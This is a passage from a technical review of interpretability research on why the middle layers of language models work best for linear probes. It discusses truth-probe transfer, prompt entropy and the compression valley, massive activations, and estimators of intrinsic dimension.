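| Mistral, maths | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
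| Llama 3, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3, WinoBias | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3, maths | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Moving to the answer token often raised AUROC by 0.1 or more. The first column shows that probes can already predict fairly well at the end of the question, before the model has produced an answer, whether that answer will be correct. They may be detecting how hard the question is, or whether the model has information about the subject. A layer that works well for hallucination detection could therefore be aligned with difficulty at least as much as with truth.

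### How far the probes transfer

If a probe has found a general representation of truth, it should also work on other datasets. Orgad and colleagues tested this across ten datasets, from trivia and maths to film reviews. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.5 on datasets they hadn't trained on. But the test was lenient, because the researchers used the best layer and token for each test dataset and counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 in case the direction had reversed. Little advantage remained when they subtracted the AUROC of a simple baseline, which scored each answer by the lowest logit among its tokens. Probes did sometimes transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts.

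*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with seven datasets. Probes transferred between three sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between those sets and questions on biology or maths. The paper also compared the probes' weight vectors. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and probes with more similar weights tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59).

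"Orthogonal" is too strong for this. The model's hidden states have 3,584 coordinates, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. Two probes with a similarity of 0.3 would share far more than chance predicts, even if not enough for good transfer. The main results come from the model's last layer, with similar results at 75% of its depth, so they don't rule out more agreement in the middle layers.

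Poulis and colleagues show that how well a probe transfers can depend heavily on the layer. Their probes for simple facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", labelling true statements false and false ones true. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both simple and negated statements.

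A feature for whether a city and a country belong together would produce this pattern. It separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Australia" perfectly, but negation reverses which of the two is true. Poulis and colleagues compared a direction that reverses under negation with one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and the stable one about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33, and in later layers the stable direction explained more. Layer 12 is also where *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found the best class separation for Llama-3.1-8B, so a high ratio doesn't guarantee that the model has finished separating truth from wording.

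The features that a layer makes available also depend partly on what the prompt asks the model to do. When Poulis and colleagues put a question such as "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the probes for simple facts learned almost perpendicular directions, and some probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to facts. At layer 25, the average AUROC of probes trained on single-step arithmetic rose from 0.96 to 1.0 on three factual tasks.

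Choosing a layer by validation performance on one dataset can therefore select a shortcut. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), this procedure picked layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two lie-detection probes, and both were weak or close to chance on most other evaluations. Using a later layer did not reliably fix the problem, as one of these probes had scores ranging from 0.000 to 0.956 at layer 36.

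A stricter test of alignment would choose the layer using some kinds of true and false statements and score it on others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) does part of this by choosing the layer with the best average transfer between domains. It settles on layer 33 of 80 for Llama-3.3-70B. In every model family it tests, the best layer is the same before and after chat training, which suggests that pretraining largely determines the position of this layer.

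## The third hypothesis: compressed information

Under the third hypothesis, intermediate layers discard redundant detail and keep the structure that a task needs, so a probe's input contains less irrelevant variation. Suppose that the average vectors of two classes lie two standard deviations apart, and that a simple probe estimates the direction between them from 100 labelled texts. If the vectors vary equally in 10 directions, the probe classifies about 83% of new texts correctly, close to the best possible 84%. If they vary in 1,000 directions, small errors in the estimate add up and accuracy falls to about 62%. With 9,000 labelled texts, it would return to 83%. Compression could therefore help a probe, mostly when labels are scarce.

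The variation in this example is between texts, but prompt entropy and curvature, the usual measures of compression in this literature, describe the tokens within a single text. This difference causes much of the trouble with the third hypothesis.

### The information bottleneck

The idea that a good representation forgets things goes back to the *information bottleneck*, which Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the principle. A representation $T$ of an input $X$ should keep as much information as possible about the label $Y$ and as little as possible about everything else in $X$. Formally, it should minimise

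$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $\beta$ sets how much a bit about the label is worth.

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely film reviews, half of them positive. A representation that identifies the exact review carries 10 bits about the input and 1 bit about the verdict. One that records only the verdict carries 1 bit about each. With $\beta = 2$, the objective is 8 for the first and −1 for the second, so the second is much better. (A representation that stores nothing at all gets 0.)

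In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that neural networks learn to compress in this way without being explicitly trained to. In their small networks, the hidden layers first gained information about the label and then lost information about the input. They argued that this second phase, compression, helps networks generalise to new examples. Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with ReLU instead of tanh as the activation function, and the compression phase disappeared.

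The dispute is largely about how to measure $I(X;T)$. An ordinary network has no randomness, so unless two inputs produce exactly the same activations, $T$ identifies $X$ and the true mutual information never falls. To get a number that changes, researchers sort the activations into bins and treat all values in a bin as equal. The tanh function squeezes its inputs into the range from −1 to 1, turning 3 and 6 into 0.995 and 0.99999, which land in the same bin unless the bins are very narrow. The measured information therefore drops when training pushes many units towards the ends of the range. ReLU leaves 3 and 6 unchanged. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that the compression phase comes from functions like tanh, which flatten out at both ends, and isn't inherent to learning.

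Later results were mixed. Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), lists several studies that found compression with ReLU. One found it only with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and others found that it depended on the initial weights or that the estimates depended on bin width. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) mentions an analysis of infinitely wide networks that found no compression phase, and another of networks with added noise, in which compression came from hidden states clustering together. So some trained networks compress by some definitions, but the results are not general enough to infer that transformers do.

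Even if the principle were a law, it would not predict a peak in the middle layers. By the data-processing inequality, the full set of token vectors can lose information about the text as depth increases but cannot gain it, so the final layer is at least as compressed as any other. Under the principle, a network should also keep what predicts the training label, which for a decoder is the next token. The network could therefore drop a detail that a probe needs, such as whether an answer is true.

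### Prompt entropy and curvature

Prompt entropy starts from the matrix $Z$ that holds one layer's vectors for a single prompt, with one row per token. If $\sigma_j$ are its singular values, then

$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}, \qquad H(Z) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

If a prompt has four tokens with vectors of equal length in four perpendicular directions, each share is 1/4 and the entropy is log 4, or 1.39 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). If two of the tokens share one direction and the other two share another, the entropy is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If all four vectors are the same, it is 0. Researchers often divide the entropy by its largest possible value, so that the normalised entropy lies between 0 and 1 for prompts of any length.

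Because the shares use squared lengths, a long vector contributes far more than a short one. Low entropy can therefore mean either that the token vectors have become similar or only that one is much longer than the rest.

Curvature treats the token vectors $z_1, \dots, z_L$ as stops on a path. Let $s_k = z_{k+1} - z_k$ be the step from token $k$ to the next one, and $\varphi_k$ the angle between steps $s_k$ and $s_{k+1}$. Curvature is the mean of these angles over the prompt:

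$$\text{curvature} = \frac{\varphi_1 + \varphi_2 + \dots + \varphi_{L-2}}{L-2}, \qquad \cos\varphi_k = \frac{s_k \cdot s_{k+1}}{\lVert s_k\rVert\,\lVert s_{k+1}\rVert}.$$

A path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) doesn't turn, so its curvature is 0°. If the last point is (1, 1) instead, the path turns by 90°. Random vectors in a large space are nearly perpendicular, and a path through perpendicular vectors of equal length turns by 120° at every step, because each step undoes part of the one before.

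Hosseini and Fedorenko applied this measure to language models in 2023. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their results as showing that curvature starts near the chance level in early layers and is lowest in the middle layers, particularly for predictable text. This pattern fits the third hypothesis, and Wang and colleagues use low curvature as their sign of compression.

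But a straight path doesn't require the model to discard anything. If 100 tokens lie at equal distances along a line, the curvature is 0° and each token's place on the line still identifies it exactly. Curvature can also stay the same when prompt entropy changes. Adding the same very long vector to every token brings prompt entropy close to 0 but leaves every step between tokens, and so every angle, unchanged.

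Hosseini and Fedorenko connected straightening to prediction instead of compression. A straight path is easy to continue, so a model that predicts the next token might benefit from one. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) supports this reading with 600 passages from a dataset that requires long-range context. In Gemma-2-27B, the paths became straighter with depth and then bent again in the final layers. The effect was weaker when the researchers shuffled the tokens of each passage, which keeps the same words but makes them much harder to predict. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* also reports that curvature predicts the model's uncertainty about the next token. A layer with low curvature may therefore encode how the text is likely to continue, which could help a probe for reasons unrelated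 to redundancy.

### The compression valley

Skean and colleagues found that prompt entropy in Pythia falls sharply in the middle layers and then recovers, a pattern since known as the *compression valley*. The dip is deeper in larger Pythia models, at least between 14 million and 1 billion parameters. It also deepens during training, while the first layers settle early. Since these models also tend to do best on embedding tasks around the middle layers, Skean and colleagues suggest that these layers filter out noise and keep what matters. The inverse rank correlations in Pythia-410M fit this account.

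They attribute the valley to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict each item from the ones before it. Their five image models provide some of the best evidence linking the valley to accuracy. Only AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, is autoregressive. It is also the only one with an entropy valley and the only one whose accuracy peaks at an intermediate layer. But with a single autoregressive model, anything else peculiar to AIM or to next-patch prediction could explain the peak just as well.

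Entropy rises again after the valley, which is a problem for the idea that the middle layers discard information. Later layers cannot restore a detail that is gone, so the model must have rearranged or rescaled what was already there. This fits Rizwan and colleagues' finding that token identity partially recovers after the middle layers, since the identity must have survived in some form.

Skean and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether low entropy is good. They compared the base model Qwen 2.5 with a version that had extra training in mathematics and step-by-step reasoning. The version with extra training had higher prompt entropy, which they interpret as keeping more context for reasoning. They also prove that low prompt entropy limits how far apart the average vectors of different prompts can spread, which seems like a disadvantage for a probe. Either result can count as a success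 if low entropy is interpreted as useful filtering in one experiment and high entropy as useful context in another.

### Entropy and exam scores

*Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024) looked for a direct link between entropy and performance. It compared two models with 8 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Llama 3 answered 63.85% of the questions correctly and Mamba2 26.76%. In Llama 3, the correlation between the entropy of intermediate layers and accuracy was −0.43. Mamba2 showed no such relationship and no similar compression. The paper suggests that Llama 3 does better because its middle layers discard irrelevant details.

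This correlation is across exam subjects, not layers. Llama 3 tends to do better in subjects whose questions produce low entropy, but that doesn't mean layers with lower entropy make better inputs for a probe. The accuracy also comes from the model's own answers, which the last layer produces, rather than from a probe. A correlation of −0.43 leaves about 82% of the variation between subjects unexplained, and with 57 subjects the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.62 to −0.19.

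Differences between the questions could produce the correlation even if compression has no effect on accuracy. For example, unnormalised entropy grows with prompt length, so if subjects with long questions are also harder, accuracy will be lower where entropy is higher.

The comparison with Mamba2 adds very little. MMLU questions have four options, so Mamba2's score of 26.76% is barely better than guessing. When a model guesses in every subject, the differences between its scores are mostly luck and would not correlate with entropy, however much its middle layers compressed information.

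### Better middle layers without a valley

The same two papers contain the strongest observational evidence against the hypothesis. Skean and colleagues found that BERT's prompt entropy stays high throughout the network, and that Mamba's is much flatter than Pythia's. Yet BERT and Mamba both do better on embedding tasks at an intermediate layer than at the final one. The 2024 paper by Skean and colleagues reports the size of this advantage for three models, averaged over tasks from the same benchmark.

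| Model | Last layer | Best layer | Lead (points) | Tasks on which the last layer was not the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 130M | 46.9% | 50.9% | 4.0 | 100% |
| Pythia 410M | 49.8% | 53.3% | 3.5 | 96.6% |
| LLM2Vec 8B | 64.7% | 66.8% | 2.1 | 100% |

Of the three models, Mamba has the largest middle-layer lead over the final layer. If compression in the middle layers caused this advantage, Pythia's lead should be much larger than Mamba's. The comparison is imperfect because the published entropy curves are for a larger Mamba with 370 million parameters, but that model's curve doesn't have a deep valley.

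LLM2Vec retrains Llama 3 to produce good text vectors. Its unsupervised and supervised versions both became more robust to typos than the original Llama 3, but prompt entropy rose in the unsupervised version and fell in the supervised one. Better text vectors therefore don't require lower entropy.

Middle layers could outperform the final layer for different reasons in different architectures, through compression in Pythia and something else in BERT and Mamba. Nothing rules this out, but it would remove the simplest argument for the hypothesis, that the entropy valley coincides with the performance peak. The two don't always coincide even among decoders. Rizwan and colleagues found that entropy reached its low point and began to rise again around the mid-network dip in semantic performance. Performance improved only later, once entropy was rising.

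### One enormous token

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute the valley to *massive activations*. In many decoders, the first token's vector, usually that of a beginning-of-sequence marker, grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 after a few layers. The very large values sit in a few coordinates and persist until the last part of the network, when the token vectors become similar in length again.

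*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the huge values to a small number of early feed-forward blocks, which strongly amplify any token whose vector points in a particular direction. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so the values stay there. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) locates the jump in a single layer of each model studied, such as layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. After that layer, the first token's vector is almost the same for every prompt, so it carries almost no information about the text.

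Such a vector has to dominate the entropy calculation. Let $x_0$ be the first token's vector and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ the others. Write $M = \lVert x_0 \rVert^2$ for the squared length of the first and $R$ for the sum of the squared lengths of the rest. The theorem of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues states that the largest singular value satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \ne 0} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i,$$

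where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$. The number $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is high when the other tokens point along the same line as the first.

The proof uses the fact that $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest sum of squared projections of the token vectors onto any single direction. For the direction of $x_0$, the first token contributes its squared length, $M$, and each other token contributes $\lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i$. So $\sigma_1^2$ is at least the sum of these contributions.

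Since the squared singular values add up to $M + R$, the largest share $p_1$ is at least

$$p = \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}, \qquad c = \frac{M}{R},$$

and the entropy is low whenever $p$ is close to 1. If $r$ is the number of nonzero singular values,

$$H(Z) \le -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p) + (1-p)\log(r-1).$$

The first two terms are the entropy of splitting the total between the dominant direction and all the others. The third is the most that the other directions can add, which happens when they share the remainder equally.

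To see how strong this effect is, take ten tokens with perpendicular vectors of squared length 1. Each has a share of 1/10, so the entropy is log 10, or 2.30 nats. Now put a first token in front of them, perpendicular to all ten, with a squared length of 10,000. Its share is 10,000/10,010, or 0.9990, and each of the others has a share of about 0.0001. The entropy is now

$$-0.9990 \log 0.9990 - 10 \times 0.0000999 \log 0.0000999 \approx 0.001 + 0.009 = 0.010.$$

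(The upper bound gives the same number, because the ten small shares are equal.) Entropy has fallen by more than 99%, but the ten original vectors have not changed, so any probe trained on one of them would give the same answers as before.

In the same example, replacing the ten different vectors with ten copies of one vector lowers entropy only from 0.010 to 0.008 if the enormous first token is kept, compared with a fall from 2.30 to 0 without that token. In the valley, prompt entropy is therefore almost insensitive to the kind of compression that the hypothesis is about.

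The measurements suggest that real models are close to this example. In Pythia-410M, the upper bound nearly equals the measured entropy in the middle layers, and the alignment term $\alpha R$ is small compared with $M$, so the length of the first token accounts for nearly all of the dominance. Across six models, layer-to-layer changes in the first token's length and in entropy have an average correlation of −0.9. In Gemma 7B, the vectors all start out long, and the same imbalance develops because the model shortens the others while the first one stays long.

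The enormous vector also explains a result that Skean and colleagues interpreted as filtering. They measured entropy at several points inside each layer and found only mild compression in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, but a marked drop after the model added these outputs to the residual stream. That vector is in the residual stream, and each block's output is only a small update, so the matrix still has one gigantic row after the addition.

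### Removing the massive activation

To test the mechanism, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B and left the rest of the model unchanged. The first token's vector then grew to no more than about twice the length of the others, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits, when it would normally fall to 0.02. In Qwen2 7B and Pythia-410M, massive activations build up in more than one stage, and the valley disappeared only when they removed every stage.

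It is unclear how much compression remained, because the paper's text gives entropy in bits but its plots label the same measure "normalised". An entropy of 0.5 bits corresponds to only about 1.4 equally strong directions, so the tokens would still be very concentrated without the massive activation. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a normalised entropy of 0.5 corresponds to about 32 directions, so the tokens would vary much more once the massive activation was removed. Either way, entropy rose at least twentyfold, so this experiment is good evidence that massive activations cause most of the valley.

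Most attention heads in the middle layers of Llama 3 normally put much of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an *attention sink*. The deletion also reduced the share of heads that did so from between 85% and 100% to zero. The two effects do not always occur together. The same study reports models in which the sinks survived after the valley had gone, and *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) describes a way to train a model with strong sinks but much smaller activations.

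Low prompt entropy in a middle layer therefore shows that one direction dominates the token vectors of a prompt, but not that the other vectors have become alike or lost detail about the text. That conclusion requires the vectors to have similar lengths. The theorem that low prompt entropy limits the spread between prompts assumes that all token vectors have length 1, which is the condition that massive activations violate most. The simplest fix is to leave out the first token, or scale all token vectors to the same length, before computing the entropy. If entropy still dipped in the middle layers after this correction, that would be much better evidence of compression.

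*Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) gives an example in which entropy and capacity don't fall together. In an ordinary model, where every layer has the same number of coordinates, normalised entropy drops almost to zero in the middle layers. This collapse doesn't happen in a model built with a bottleneck, meaning fewer coordinates in its middle layers.

Curvature doesn't have this problem, because the first token's vector affects only the first step of the path, and so only one of the 98 angles in a 100-token prompt. The drop in curvature in the middle layers must therefore have another cause, so the two measures of compression don't reflect a single process, even where both fall.

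### The case for compression

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still think that compression helps with embedding tasks. In their account, a decoder works in three phases. In roughly the first 20% of the layers, attention mixes information widely between tokens. From there to about 85% of the depth, massive activations compress the representation and attention sinks stop most of the mixing. In the last layers, the lengths of the token vectors even out and the model refines its prediction of the next token. Embedding tasks benefit from the second phase because they need only a few broad distinctions, such as topic or sentiment, while generating text also needs the third. They argue that linear probing is easier when the relevant features lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

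Their accuracy curves peak between 25% and 75% of depth, which fits the hypothesis. But the second phase covers about two thirds of the network, so a peak at a random layer would probably fall inside it too. Entropy also cannot explain where in this phase the peak lies. In Llama 3 8B, the massive activation appears in the first layer and entropy is low almost everywhere after that, yet probe accuracy keeps rising for many more layers.

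The argument about subspaces is reasonable when the subspace holds the vectors of many different texts, as in the example of the probe with 100 labels. But the dominant direction in the valley belongs to a token that is nearly identical in every prompt, so a probe could not use it to tell any two texts apart.

A version of the argument based on attention sinks seems more promising. A head that puts its attention weight on the first token adds almost nothing to the other tokens, because the first token's value vector is close to zero. The paper suggests that this prevents *over-mixing*, in which repeated averaging makes all the tokens similar. If so, massive activations could help a probe by keeping the token vectors distinct, which is nearly the opposite of compressing them.

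### The missing test

The ablation shows that massive activations lower prompt entropy, but it does not show whether lower entropy improves probe accuracy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report only entropy, attention sinks and vector lengths after the intervention. The most direct test of the third hypothesis would be to train probes on each layer of a model after removing its massive activations, and no published study appears to have done this.

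Shi and colleagues come fairly close by masking some of the coordinates through which the massive activation affects attention, though they did not remove the activation itself. With 10% of the coordinates masked, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B gained between 0.09 and 0.85 points on five benchmarks, so weakening the activation's influence did no harm and may have helped slightly. But these scores, like those on MMLU above, are based on the model's own answers and don't measure individual layers.

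The basic version of the missing experiment would take little compute. One would apply the ablation to Llama 3 8B, check that entropy stays high, train a new probe on every layer and compare the accuracy curve with the original. If compression explains the middle layers' lead over the final layer, that lead should shrink or disappear. The probes must be new because the intervention changes the vectors, and an old probe could fail only because the information has moved. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this point about a related method, in which researchers delete the direction that a probe uses. The information often remains readable along other directions, so researchers need to train another probe before they can interpret the result.

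A probe on the last token never receives the first token's vector. Shrinking that vector in the stored hidden states would greatly raise prompt entropy without changing the probe's score, so entropy itself cannot affect this probe. A massive activation can affect it only through the attention of other tokens while the model is running.

This makes a fall in accuracy after the ablation hard to interpret. Removing the massive activation also removes the attention sinks, which forces the heads to attend more to other tokens and may damage the whole model. A model trained to have sinks without massive activations, like the one in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, would help separate the two effects. If its middle layers still beat its final layer by the usual margin, the valley isn't necessary for the advantage.

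Pythia's training checkpoints would allow another check without any intervention. In Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the massive activation and the valley both appear around step 1,000 of 143,000. Probes trained on checkpoints from just before and after that point would show whether the middle layers start to outperform the final layer at the same time.

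## The fourth hypothesis: high effective capacity

Effective capacity here means the number of independent ways a layer's hidden states vary from one input to the next. Every layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B has the same number of weights and produces vectors with 4,096 coordinates, so neither figure can explain why one layer suits a probe better than another. If the last-token vectors of 10,000 answers all lay on one curve, a single number would be enough to specify any of them, whereas if they vary in 20 independent ways, a probe has 20 numbers to work with and a better chance of finding a difference between true and false answers.

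*Intrinsic dimension* (ID) is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on the surface where the vectors lie. A rolled-up sheet of paper has an ID of 2, although it sits in three-dimensional space. If the simplest version of the fourth hypothesis is right, probes should do best at the layers where ID is highest.

### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

Wang and colleagues estimate ID with TwoNN, a method that Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each vector, TwoNN uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a line, the second neighbour is often much further away than the first. In a space with many dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so the two nearest neighbours tend to be almost equally far away.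 The ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ therefore tends to be closer to 1 when the dimension is higher.

Suppose that the vectors around a given point are scattered evenly over a $d$-dimensional surface. The volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power $d$. Let $V_1$ be the volume of the ball that just reaches the nearest neighbour, and $V_2$ the volume of the shell between the two neighbours. Then

$$\frac{V_2}{V_1} = \frac{r_2^d - r_1^d}{r_1^d} = \mu^d - 1.$$

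For evenly scattered points, $V_1$ and $V_2$ are independent draws from the same exponential distribution, and the chance that $V_2/V_1$ exceeds $x$ is $1/(1+x)$. (For $x = 1$ this is one half, as it must be by symmetry.) Setting $x = m^d - 1$ gives

$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-d}.$$

The density of the points cancels out, so crowded and sparse regions give the same distribution of ratios. The median ratio is 2 when $d = 1$ and only 1.07 when $d = 10$.

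The corresponding probability density is $d\,\mu^{-(d+1)}$, so the log-likelihood of $N$ observed ratios is $N \log d - (d+1)\sum_i \log \mu_i$. It is highest at

$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mu_i}.$$

For ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, the logarithms are 0.095, 0.182, 0.262 and 0.336. They add up to 0.876, so the estimate is 4/0.876, or about 4.6.

Facco and colleagues fit a straight line instead. Since $-\log P(\mu > m) = d \log m$, plotting the left side against $\log m$ should give a line through the origin with slope $d$. For the same four ratios, the slope is about 4.7 after dropping the largest, which would lie infinitely high on the plot. If the ratios are independent, the standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate is roughly $\hat{d}/\sqrt{N}$. With four ratios this is 2.3, which makes the estimate nearly useless, but with 10,000 answers it is only 1% of the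 estimate.

### What can distort the estimate

TwoNN works well when the data meet its assumptions. With 2,500 points, Facco and colleagues estimated 14.09 dimensions for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) also ranks it near the top of its class. But on 20-dimensional data with many extreme values, Facco and colleagues' estimate was 6.05, rising to 22.16 after they dropped the largest tenth of the ratios.

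Multiplying every hidden state by the same number changes neither TwoNN nor RankMe. Adding the same vector to every hidden state can change RankMe but not TwoNN, which depends only on the distances between points. TwoNN is sensitive to sample size, noise and the distance scale at which the data are examined. Its derivation requires the points to be evenly scattered out to each point's second neighbour, and meeting this requirement takes more data as the dimension rises.

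Sample size also affects the scale at which ID is measured. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points over a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 perpendicular directions. Subsamples of around 1,000 points gave the expected ID of 2. With more points, the nearest neighbours were so close together that the noise made up much of the distance between them, and the estimate rose. They recommend computing ID on subsamples of different sizes and looking for a range where it stays constant.

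Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) offer another way to change the scale in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*. Their estimator, Gride, compares distances to more remote neighbours, such as the 32nd and 64th, and is more robust to noise. Wang and colleagues use plain TwoNN, so their ID curves describe the smallest possible scale, where noise matters most.

The choice of texts also affects the measured ID. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared hidden states at nouns and prepositions in Qwen3-8B. The nouns had a higher ID in nearly every layer when the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 different prepositions. The prepositions had the higher ID when the sample contained 25 different words of each kind, with 400 examples per word.

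To find out why, they fixed the sample at 10,000 texts and varied the number of different final nouns from 1 to 10,000. Vectors for the same word cluster together, so when each noun appears many times, a vector's nearest neighbours all belong to the same noun, and ID measures how one word varies with context. When each noun is rare, the neighbours belong to other nouns, and ID measures variation across the vocabulary. The switch begins when the number of examples per noun falls to the rank of the farther neighbour the estimator uses. For TwoNN that rank is 2, so with 10,000 answers the switch would come at 5,000 different final words, assuming each is equally common. Most sets of answers probably have fewer, so TwoNN will mostly compare answers that end in the same token.

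These numbers also may not be dimensions at all. Schulte (2026) argues in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that common estimators do not track the true ID of neural representations. Another reason for doubt is that a model with a fixed vocabulary can receive only finitely many 20-token texts, so its possible hidden states are isolated points, which have dimension 0. Even if the inputs varied continuously, a smooth function could not turn a two-dimensional surface into a five-dimensional one, so the true dimension of a layer's full set of token vectors could not rise with depth. ID curves that rise and fall are therefore better read as summaries of the distances between neighbouring texts.

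### A high-dimensional phase in the middle layers

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They studied five 32-layer decoders: OPT-6.7B, Llama 3 8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 words from each of three text collections: novels, Wikipedia articles and the Pile (a mixture of web pages, books, papers and code). They recorded the last token's vector at every layer and estimated ID with Gride, choosing a scale where the estimate was stable.

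ID was only in the tens, although each vector has 4,096 coordinates. In four of the models, it entered a high phase around layer 6 or 7 that was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, this phase lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models also had a second peak near the output, lower than the first except in OLMo. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reproduces the middle peak with TwoNN and 100-word sequences, and finds a late peak in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen.

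The middle peak depends on meaningful text and on training. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of each collection, ID stayed low throughout the network. Shuffling keeps the word frequencies the same, so the variety of final words can't explain the difference. In Pythia, the peak grew during training.

They then trained probes on every layer to see what the high-ID layers contain. Two tasks concerned surface form, namely how long a sentence is and which of 1,000 words it contains. Accuracy on both fell through the peak, although accuracy on word content tended to recover afterwards. Three other tasks were to detect swapped neighbouring words, clauses in the wrong order, and a word that makes no sense in its sentence. Accuracy on these reached or came close to its maximum within the high-ID phase.

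Linear classifiers trained to recognise positive film reviews and toxic comments showed the same pattern. OPT is the most informative case, because both its ID peak and its rise in accuracy came later than in the other models. If accuracy depended only on depth, OPT's would have risen at the same layers as the others'.

To compare models, Cheng and colleagues used *information imbalance*. For each text $i$, one finds its nearest neighbour $n(i)$ in representation $A$ and looks up that neighbour's rank by distance in representation $B$:

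$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{rank}_B\big(i, n(i)\big)$$

The result is close to 0 if neighbours in $A$ are also neighbours in $B$, and close to 1 if $A$ carries no information about $B$. With 10,000 texts, an average rank of 500 gives 0.1. The imbalance was consistently low between layers in the high-ID phases of two models, so separately trained models put the same texts close together there. Some pairs of layers outside the peaks also matched well, so a high ID isn't necessary for agreement.

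Models with an earlier peak also predicted the next token better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the layer where the peak starts and the prediction loss. This correlation is based on only 15 combinations of model and text collection, and the three combinations for each model are hardly independent.

These results link the ID peak to the rise in accuracy but not to the fall. After the peak, ID dropped substantially, but accuracy on grammar, meaning, sentiment and toxicity stayed roughly constant in most models. If probing accuracy depended on the extra dimensions, it should have dropped with them. Cheng and colleagues claim only that the peak layers are the first to transfer well to other tasks, not that they transfer best.

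### Brain recordings and dimension

In a companion study, *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) tested whether the high-ID layers also best predict brain activity. They used scans of three people who each listened to 20 hours of podcast stories. For every layer of four models, they fitted a linear map from hidden states to the activity in each *voxel*, a small cube of brain tissue. They then correlated each layer's dimension with how well that layer predicted the scans.

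| Measure of dimension | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID (Gride) | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Linear directions that hold 99% of the variance | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Participation ratio | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

The participation ratio is another count of linear directions. It equals $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. A few very strong directions can bring it close to 1.

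Two smooth curves can easily correlate highly, as discussed earlier, and OPT-125M has only 12 layers. The training history of Pythia-6.9B is stronger evidence. Over nine checkpoints, ID and brain prediction grew together, and the layer with the highest ID moved before settling at layer 13, where brain prediction also peaked. The architecture stayed the same, so the position of the peak must come from what the model learned.

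The table does little to distinguish the fourth hypothesis from the first, though. Counting linear directions worked about as well as ID in the three OPT models, so the result could equally support RankMe. The two peaks also don't always coincide. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), which predicts brain responses from image captions, reports that prediction peaks after the high-ID phase.

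### Peak or valley?

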